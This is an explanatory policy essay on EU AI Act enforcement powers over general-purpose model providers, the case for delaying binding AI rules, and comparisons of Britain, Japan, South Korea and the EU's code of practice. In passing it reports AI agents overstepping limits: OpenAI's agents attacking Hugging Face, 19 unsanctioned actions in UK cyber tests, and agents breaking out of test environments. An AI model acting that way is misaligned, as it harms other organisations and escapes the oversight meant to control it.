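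Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, earns €2 billion a year in the EU from one model, and refuses a Commission request to withdraw that model. The highest possible fine is €600 million, less than four months of the model's EU sales. On those numbers alone, the provider might prefer to pay. But it would also face a second request, presumably a second fine, and customers who do not want to depend on a model the Commission wants withdrawn.

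The AI Office could also turn to the provider's own products, where it has stronger tools:

| | The GPAI model | The provider's own AI system built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Compulsory request | Voluntary request or compulsory decision |
| Inspection of premises | None | Yes, in the EU |
| Removal from the market | On request, with a fine for refusal | By order |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
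| Binding commitments | Only on systemic risk | On any duty under the Act |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches; 7% or €35 million for banned practices |

The Omnibus created most of the right-hand column. Its wording on daily penalties is clumsy, but on the natural reading the provider in the example would pay up to about €2.7 million for each day it defied an order about its chatbot, or €1 billion over a year. The provider faces no comparable daily penalty over the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 101* mentions "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to fix the amount, but no provision on GPAI models lets the Commission impose one.

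The AI Office could search an OpenAI office in the EU for evidence about ChatGPT but not for evidence about the model behind it. It may use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act, which on its face includes a case about the model, though OpenAI would contest that reading.

### Promises that become binding

Before it asks for information, access or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce the risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

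Such settlements are quick, and the people who know the model best help to design them. But a decision that accepts a promise does not establish what the Act required, so the next provider learns little from it. The public also has to trust that officials did not settle for too little in a private negotiation.

If a provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case, but it is less certain that it can also impose a fine. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a measure the Commission requested as a ground for fines, whereas a commitment is offered by the provider. For AI systems, the Omnibus explicitly makes a broken commitment punishable. The Commission would no doubt argue that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act in any case. It may be right, but a provider would have grounds to dispute this.

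### What refusal costs

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or does not carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine for any of these failures is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

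The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Below €500 million the limit is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30 percent of a year's sales.

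Small companies face lower maximum fines for most breaches concerning AI systems than for those concerning GPAI models. Under the Omnibus, the limit for a "small mid-cap", a company somewhat larger than a small business, is the lower of the two figures. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €3 million for most breaches concerning a system, but up to €15 million for breaches concerning a GPAI model, because Article 101 does not lower the limit for smaller companies. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate, so a small provider is unlikely to be fined close to the limit.

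The maximum fine also depends on whose turnover counts. The law firm Freshfields reads the rule as referring to the turnover of the whole group. For a subsidiary with sales of €200 million in a group with sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion on that reading, and €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counted.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent, for model providers that break the rules and for those that ignore information requests or refuse access. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Mondaq traces that figure to Article 99(5), which concerns false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. The single limit is sensible, because a provider that knew it had broken the rules could otherwise lower its maximum fine by withholding the evidence.

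The 3 percent maximum fine is modest by the standards of EU law on technology companies. Christoph notes that the maximum is 4 percent under the General Data Protection Regulation and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act. When setting a fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including those in a code of practice.

### What the provider can say in its defence

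Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words in total, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but the provider can ask for an extension before the deadline.

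The provider may see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, without other companies' business secrets. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not tell their client what the confidential parts contain. This is a reasonable way to protect competitors who have given evidence. But the provider's own engineers, who are best able to explain a technical finding, may never see all the evidence for it, and three weeks is not long for the outsiders to make up for that.

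Requests for measures are subject to the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, which Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends to GPAI providers. Under that law (European Union, 2024), an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also hear the company first, with at least 10 working days to prepare. If the matter is too urgent, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

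Article 94 may also address a complaint from AI & Partners, which objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access to its model before it had to comply. The Commission demands access by decision, so the provider can at least argue that it has a right to be heard first. The provider can also challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, but this does not automatically suspend the decision, and the provider would have to request suspension separately. The Court has full power to decide on fines itself and may cancel, reduce or raise them.

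The Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, the measures do not work, the provider breaks its commitments, the information turns out to have been misleading, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. As PPC Land points out, this leaves the provider with continuing uncertainty after closure, but a firm guarantee that the case will stay closed would make little sense when the provider can retrain the model soon afterwards.

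The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to 1 October 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

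### Is an order that blocks a launch a licence?

The EU does not require a licence for GPAI models. A provider must tell the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but it need not wait for a reply before launching the model. The powers described so far apply mainly to models already available.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that points to a breach at first sight. Because of the urgency, it may issue the order before hearing the provider.

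The EU rules differ in legal terms from a licensing system. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 March and officials have not acted because they are slow, understaffed or undecided. A licensing law would block the launch, but the EU rules would allow it. An applicant for a licence also bears the burden of proving that its model is safe enough, whereas under the EU rules the Commission has to show signs of a breach and an urgent danger, for one provider at a time, and defend its reasoning in court.

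The distinction from licensing becomes less clear once an order exists. The regulation sets no time limit for interim measures. The Digital Services Act has a very similar power, but there an order must apply for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. Without an end date, a provider under an order can reach the market only by persuading the Commission to lift it, much like an applicant for a licence. An expiry date would largely solve this problem, because the Commission would have to justify each extension. Licensing could also develop without any orders, if companies began to clear every launch with the AI Office for fear of receiving one. Such de facto licensing has been a subject of dispute in the United States.

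A provider could also argue that the Commission had no right to create the power to order interim measures. The AI Act authorises it to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but none of the Act's provisions on GPAI models mentions interim measures. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it request restrictions on a model, so an interim order only does this faster. But a request is not the same as an order, and Article 101 does not list defying an interim order among the failures the Commission may punish. No court has ruled on the point.

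The Act comes close to licensing for some AI systems. Certain high-risk systems, including some that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, need an independent assessment before they go on sale. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is responsible for those assessments if it supervises the system, and certification bodies carry them out on the Commission's behalf. From December 2027, a company that builds a face recognition service on its own general-purpose model could need a certificate for the service but not for the model.

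There are reasons for this apparent inconsistency. An assessor can check a face recognition system against a list of requirements for a known use. A GPAI model has thousands of uses, many of them unforeseen at release, and there is no agreed test that would justify an official in calling it safe. Licensing might therefore delay a release only for the official to guess whether the model is safe, and the public would hold the official partly responsible for the result. It would also favour large developers, which can wait more easily than small ones.

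The opposing argument is strongest for models with published weights. The provider of a hosted model can correct it or switch it off if a danger is discovered after release, so supervision after release has a fair chance of working. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, neither a withdrawal request nor a fine can retrieve the copies. Of the Commission's powers, only an interim measure could prevent the harm from such a model, and only if the Commission learns of the danger before the provider publishes the weights.

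## Starting without binding duties: the argument for waiting and its test

Most governments have given their supervisors far weaker powers than the AI Office has, and many did so deliberately. The argument for waiting assumes that officials will know more later, that rules written too early are hard to correct, that the harm in the meantime is bearable, and that the government will take the stronger step when it is needed. Each assumption is plausible, and some governments have relied on them openly, though lobbying also explains some delays.

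### Will officials know more later?

In 2023 few officials had ever tested a leading model, and AI agents could barely finish simple tasks. A law written that year would probably have dealt with chatbots and missed the risk of agents breaking out of test environments. The British government relied on this reasoning in February 2024, when it accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but only once people understood the risks better.

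Under soft rules, however, officials see what companies choose to show them, so they do not learn just by waiting. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that British testers were evaluating the newest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", so access apparently depended on both.

Defenders of waiting can point to how much testers have learned with developers' consent, including the 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in its own cyber tests. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute also briefed the Prime Minister in November on the growing risks. This argument works better for Britain, which has a strong institute, than for countries that have none. Officials can also have good evidence about models and still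 not know what to require of them. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions on testing name a type of test without stating what counts as a pass.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a deeper problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. On this view, officials who wait learn more about a technology's effects but lose influence over it.

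The Collingridge dilemma applies only partly to GPAI models. Providers replace their models every few months, so a new rule on training or testing can take effect with the next model. The products and habits that grow up around a model are much harder to change, and nobody can recall published weights. Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than either haste or delay. For AI, that might mean starting with a binding duty to report incidents, which a legislature can easily repeal and which gives officials information in the meantime. Supporters of waiting can answer that even this duty is hard to draft. Schwab and colleagues found that most existing reporting provisions name a body to report to but leave out what triggers the duty, the deadline, or both.

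### Are early mistakes costly, and is the interim harm bearable?

Early rules can become outdated. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers dozens of models that are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers must pay to comply until the threshold changes. Early rules may also delay access to new models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no AI-specific duties for developers, so the AI Act can hardly explain much more than the four-percentage-point difference. Data protection law or the companies' own commercial choices might explain the rest.

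Legislatures can also correct their mistakes. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. That is fairly quick for a law that 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on, though companies that had prepared for the original dates had spent money earlier than they needed to. Waiting can also lead to expensive corrections. Without official guidance, firms build compliance systems around their own interpretations, and Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that these systems become expensive to unify later.

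Supporters of deferral have two good points about interim harm. First, existing law still applies while a government waits. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that firms that deploy AI in Britain remain subject to data protection, equality and consumer law. Second, harm counts against waiting only if binding rules would have prevented it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had legal duties in the EU, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. Nobody can be sure that a British law would have stopped the attack.

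The premise is weakest for harms that are very large or permanent. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. This is one person's estimate and nobody can check it. But if the true figure were even a hundredth of that, and rules could reduce it, the expected harm of a few years' delay would be large. Less speculatively, some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely, as British members of parliament heard this autumn. A government could reasonably wait to regulate most harms and still act early on those it could not undo.

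### What the argument requires: an invented example

The remaining premise, that the stronger step will come, is a prediction about the government's own conduct. Governments do often legislate after a disaster. The US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. But such laws arrive too late for the people already harmed. While a government waits, the companies grow richer, their customers grow more dependent on them, and the ministers who promised to act leave office. Supporters of waiting can reply that a government that has spent the time building a testing institute will write a better law when it acts. That is true, but being able to write a better law does not commit the government to passing one.

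A small calculation shows how much depends on this premise. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose that binding rules now would bring expected error costs of 5, from duties that turn out to be pointless or badly aimed. Waiting would bring expected interim harm of 2. If binding rules never come, the cost is a further 20. Let *p* be the chance that they do come in time. Then:

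- acting now costs 5;
- waiting costs 2 + 20 × (1 − *p*).

Waiting is cheaper when 20 × (1 − *p*) is less than 3, so *p* must be above 85 percent. At 90 percent, waiting costs 4, which is less than acting. At 50 percent, it costs 12, more than twice as much as acting. A minister therefore needs more than a belief that a later law is "likely", in the ordinary sense of the word, to justify waiting.

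The result changes with the assumptions, some of which favour waiting and some of which don't:

| Change to the example | Chance of later binding rules needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Errors from acting now cost 10 instead of 5 | 60% |
| Interim harm is 4 instead of 2 | 95% |
| Never getting binding rules costs 10 instead of 20 | 70% |
| Later rules also contain errors, costing 1 | about 89% |
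| Rules made now have a one-in-ten chance of never being enforced, which also costs 20 | 75% |

The last row matters because supporters of early law tend to assume that somebody will enforce it. If enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile, as Anton Leicht argues, early law is worth less and waiting looks better. But if interim harm reaches 5, waiting cannot be the better choice, however certain the later law is.

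The first three premises concern how large these harms are, and all three are open to disagreement. But as long as never having binding rules is by far the greatest harm, the case for waiting depends mostly on how likely the rules are to come. Several governments have now waited long enough to provide some evidence of that.

### Britain: a promise with no date

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields and chose not to make the principles legally binding. They expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but neither that government nor its successors added one.

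In February 2024 the same government said it would consider binding measures for the developers of the most capable models only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and ministers concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Ministers would also have to lack confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and they would need targeted measures that did not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

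Each condition is sensible, but together they made a poor trigger. Ministers did not make anyone responsible for deciding whether the conditions were met, and they set no date for checking. Even if all of them were met, the government had promised only to "consider" acting. Five months later it lost a general election, and the conditions lapsed.

The Labour Party won that election with a firmer commitment. Its manifesto, as quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which lists a new government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in looser terms. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. Hansen, who writes for the left-wing magazine *Chartist*, thinks it dropped the pledge to please large technology companies. The unconditional promise,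 like the conditional one before it, did not lead to a binding law. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, and Mondaq reports no movement towards a bill under him either.

By the autumn of 2026 some of the conditions from 2024 looked close to being met. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Those powers would go further than the AI Office's, which do not expressly cover training. Parliament's Joint Committee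 on Human Rights had also called for an AI law in September. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter.

Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the chairs of the Commons committees. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported beforehand that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI becomes more capable. But he told the committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He wants the members of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. He conceded that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. He also asked the companies to be transparent, but this does not bind them.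 The government has no timetable for an AI bill.

There is a reasonable case for this order. The leading developers are foreign and Britain depends on access to their models, as Smith emphasises, so a strict national rule might lead companies to release their models later in Britain. But the condition for legislating has changed since 2024, when it was evidence about risk, which British officials could gather themselves. It is now agreement among governments that disagree about a great deal, which Britain cannot bring about alone.

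Britain has taken one legislative step. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Smith says an energy company's use of a model could bring the model's developer within the law as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the amendment much more narrowly, as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Under the bill, companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller's firm, HelmGuard, works on AI security, so he has an interest in wider rules. But he also reports that when an MP asked the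 minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

The two readings are partly compatible, because a clause can apply to many companies and still be used only after an incident. The government will fill in the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI. The bill does move towards hard rules, but it is a small step compared with the law Labour promised in 2024.

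Events seem to have moved the government more than any stated condition did. At the end of November a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and the AI Security Institute's letter reached Burnham at about the same time. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took both to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. This somewhat supports the view that governments act when they have to. So far, though, Burnham's response consists of a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic proposal.

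Britain's experience does not prove that waiting fails, since the country has avoided the problems of a badly drafted law and its testing institute has become one of the best in the world. But nearly four years after the white paper, under a third prime minister, no British law imposes safety duties on the developers of GPAI models as such. Anyone who in 2023 put the chance of such a law by 2026 above 85 percent was probably too optimistic.

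### Japan and South Korea: two other ways to hold back

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that sets no penalties for companies. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the law's tools as guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and publish its findings. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan and classed none of them as hard law.

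Japan may not be waiting for anything. Its government did not describe the 2025 law as a first stage before fines, so the absence of fines is not a broken promise. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications, where the ministry issued guidance on national security grounds without naming a supplier, and everybody understood which one it meant. Government purchasing adds pressure, since a 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the state to have it tested before release and after a major update.

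If guidance works like this, the loss from going without binding rules is much smaller. Suppose it is 4 instead of 20. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance of later binding rules is above 25 percent, and if the loss is below 3, waiting is better even if binding rules never come. But the habit of obeying guidance may not extend to foreign developers. An American company with few staff in Tokyo and no government contracts has less reason to treat advice as an order. Schwab and colleagues base their account of how guidance works on one interview, and they note that their method records what legal texts require and cannot detect what companies do in practice.

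South Korea, by contrast, started with binding duties but delayed fines. Its AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, so the grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. This is a softer version of the EU's year without enforcement powers, because the EU wrote its date into its AI Act, whereas Korean officials decided on the grace period and can extend it.

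The end of the grace period would not change much for a large developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for the companies that train the leading models. The Korean rules also cover fewer models than the EU's, because a model must have used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, be among the most advanced, and pose a serious risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean category. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Korean Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although officials were consulting on rules for developers above the compute threshold that might partly fill the gap.

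Even so, South Korea, unlike Britain, has told companies what their duties are, given officials a legal basis for acting, and allowed fines to begin without another vote in parliament. The main uncertainty is whether officials will impose the fines.

### The European Union: one date kept, another moved

The EU set the dates for phasing in its rules in the AI Act itself. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose AI models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, as were the duties for most high-risk systems. Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, would start in August 2027.

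The GPAI date did not change, although in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause that would have included the GPAI duties. The Omnibus did delay the high-risk rules, moving the main date by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 and the date for regulated products by twelve months to 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules depended on technical standards and on authorities in every member state, and some of both were late. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, received its official reference only on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the rules were originally due to start, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). No harmonised standard exists for GPAI models, but their providers could follow the code of practice instead, and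 a single office in Brussels could begin work without waiting for 27 national authorities. Politics probably mattered too, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the GPAI rules mostly affect a few large companies, many of them American.

The same amending law also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In January the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images appeared there through its Grok chatbot. Legislators postponed one set of duties because preparations were late, but added another within months of a scandal. As in Britain, a visible harm seems to have mattered more than a general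 assessment of risk.

Legislators can postpone a date set in statute, but they have to do it in public. The European Parliament and the member states had to negotiate a new law to do so, and companies received new dates. The British bill, by contrast, lapsed without a vote or an announcement.

The AI Office could begin using its powers on 2 August, but the Act does not oblige it to use them against anyone. The European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the AI Office would continue its technical dialogues with providers and, if anything, intensify them.

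In exchange for this reliability, the EU gave up most of the knowledge that waiting is supposed to bring, because its legislators decided most of the rules' substance in 2024 and delayed only their effect. They wrote the 10^25 threshold before anyone knew how quickly models would pass it. A government that commits itself firmly to later rules has to say early what they will contain, so it can learn less before deciding. Leaving the details to later, amendable instruments reduces the problem, and the AI Act does this in part by letting the Commission update the threshold.

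### Twenty jurisdictions in July 2026

The broadest evidence of what governments usually do comes from the survey of nineteen countries and the EU that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers went through official texts in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant laws, codes, guidelines, strategies and bills, extracted 382 provisions from them, and classified each provision by who bears the duty and how binding it is. They also recorded 205 cases in which a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing on one of the four areas.

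The AI model Claude Opus helped extract most of the provisions, and the researchers checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction, mostly in writing. The team relied on machine translation with further checks for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so some errors may remain.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of them and Brazil for 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain has twelve, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but none places a duty on the provider of a GPAI model, so the count overstates how far British law binds these providers.

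The findings on evaluation bear more directly on the argument for waiting. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues describe a common sequence in Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU, where governments build the capacity to test first and put off the duties. Supporters of waiting would expect this from a careful government that wants to learn before legislating, but sceptics would also expect it from one that wants to look busy. Which explanation is right depends on whether the duties follow.

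Schwab and colleagues are not entirely consistent about South Korea. They state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated, but in their detailed findings they list a provision of the Korean Act as one of two in binding law that require evaluation and apply to the company that built the model. If the detailed findings are right, South Korea also imposes such a duty.

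The study cannot show whether soft rules harden, because it covers a single date. The 78 percent of provisions that do not bind might later become law or might never do so. To find out, researchers would have to take the soft rules that existed in, say, 2023 and count how many had since become binding. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their survey after a year, which would help, but the share of provisions that bind would still be a poor guide. If ten of the existing soft provisions became law during that year while governments published 100 new pieces of guidance, the binding share would fall from 22 to just under 20 percent, even though some soft rules had hardened.

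Of the nineteen countries in the study, only South Korea has passed binding duties for GPAI providers of its own accord. This does not show how likely waiting is to end in law, because many of the others never promised such duties and three or four years is a short time to legislate. But bills that would impose them have stalled elsewhere. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Kenya's and Nigeria's are still in committee. A Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law there and said Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major developers have not signed it. Chile's government sent a bill to its legislature in May 2024, but two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form, since the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

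## Codes of practice backed by the threat of binding rules

A company faces no consequences for staying out of Canada's voluntary code. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but it is backed by legal duties and the threat of further binding rules.

### Why a code may need a threat

Companies know their technology better than officials do, and they can rewrite a code in months, while a statute would take years. But they have little reason to write a demanding code, or to follow it. They regulate themselves more seriously if they expect the state to step in when they don't, an effect the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called "the shadow of hierarchy".

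European legislators were slow to accept self-regulation. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, it had a poor reputation on the Continent and gained ground partly because legislators backed it with law in the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Under that directive, a trader that advertises its membership of a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it may be misleading consumers, which is unlawful.

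A threat against a whole industry works differently from a threat against one company. If following a code would cost each of ten developers 4 units and official rules would cost each of them 10, the group should prefer the code when it puts the chance of official rules, should the code fail, above 40 percent. But if a single developer's refusal raises that chance by only five percentage points, refusing adds 0.5 to its expected costs and saves it 4. The industry may therefore agree on a code that each member would rather ignore, unless ignoring it also has consequences for the individual company.

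### How the AI Act uses both threats

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act set out the duties of GPAI providers and contain the threat against individual providers. A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these duties, but one that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 56 contains the threat against the industry, as it lets the Commission issue common rules if a code fails.

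Following the code is only evidence of compliance. Following a harmonised standard, a technical text that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would count for more because a company that does so is legally presumed to comply. No such standard exists for GPAI models, and months after the code appeared the Commission had not asked for one. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, also includes a provision for common specifications, which the Commission may write if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

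| Instrument | Who writes it | A provider that follows it | A provider that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | For GPAI models, independent experts chosen by the AI Office | Has evidence of compliance | Must show another adequate method |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Enjoys a presumption of compliance | Must show another adequate method |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Enjoys a presumption of compliance | Must justify a method at least as good |
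| Common rules | The Commission | Meets the duties as the Commission has spelled them out | Is probably in breach |

The Commission has given providers practical incentives to sign the code. It has said that signatories will generally enjoy more trust and that it will mainly check whether they keep the code's commitments. It may also count those commitments in a provider's favour when it sets a fine. A provider that has not signed must explain its own methods to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information.

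Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". For providers that sign it, the code sets deadlines for a first report: two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A signatory whose agent breaks into another company's servers therefore has a fixed deadline, while a provider that has not signed can take longer but must then persuade the AI Office that the delay was not undue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the code also commits signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework, a document describing how they manage the risks of their models.

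The arrangement's main attraction is that it gives the provider a real choice. A company with an unusual technical design can use methods the drafters never considered. But the AI Office has to assess every such method separately, and a small office can do this for only a few companies.

### Who wrote the GPAI code

The idea of using codes of practice came from governments that wanted less regulation. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed codes of practice. Negotiators added them to the Act during the final closed negotiations between the EU institutions, which left no public record.

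A law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the copyright rules gives the fullest account of what followed. He is well informed but hardly neutral, and a confidentiality agreement binds him and the other chairs until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them earlier.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. It chose 13 independent experts, whom it did not pay, to write the code. Most of them worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and asked for comments after each. The second draft was 66 pages long, up from 36 for the first. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

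The process was open to many people but gave model providers more access. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. After that, providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had only four plenary meetings in which few could speak. The co-chair defends this by arguing that only providers have duties under the code and that they know the technology best. Under the Act, too, providers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while other groups may "support the process". But providers also have an obvious interest in weakening rules they will have to follow.

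It is hard to tell how far the providers succeeded. The chairs did not need consensus, and the co-chair says they adopted some rules that many participants opposed. But he also believes the final text already reflected the limits of every important party, because otherwise the companies and the Commission could not have accepted it within three weeks. The safety part had 16 commitments in the third draft and ten in the final version, but some were merged, so the count alone doesn't show that the code became weaker. Nobody voted on the text, and no single body controlled the drafting, the signing and the official assessment, so an outsider who thinks a safeguard was dropped for bad reasons has no one to hold responsible.

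The Act lists the public summary of training content among the topics a code should cover, but the AI Office wrote a template for the summary in-house, with much less consultation than for the code. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the voluntary code.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the providers' duties began, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments finding the code adequate. Twenty-six companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly lets providers of less advanced models skip the safety chapter but does not mention signing only that chapter. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature anyway, and since selective signing suits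 the companies, no one has much reason to challenge it in court.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went well beyond the Act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that some other technology companies criticised the code for exceeding the Act, while others welcomed the final changes. Civil society groups and copyright holders acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

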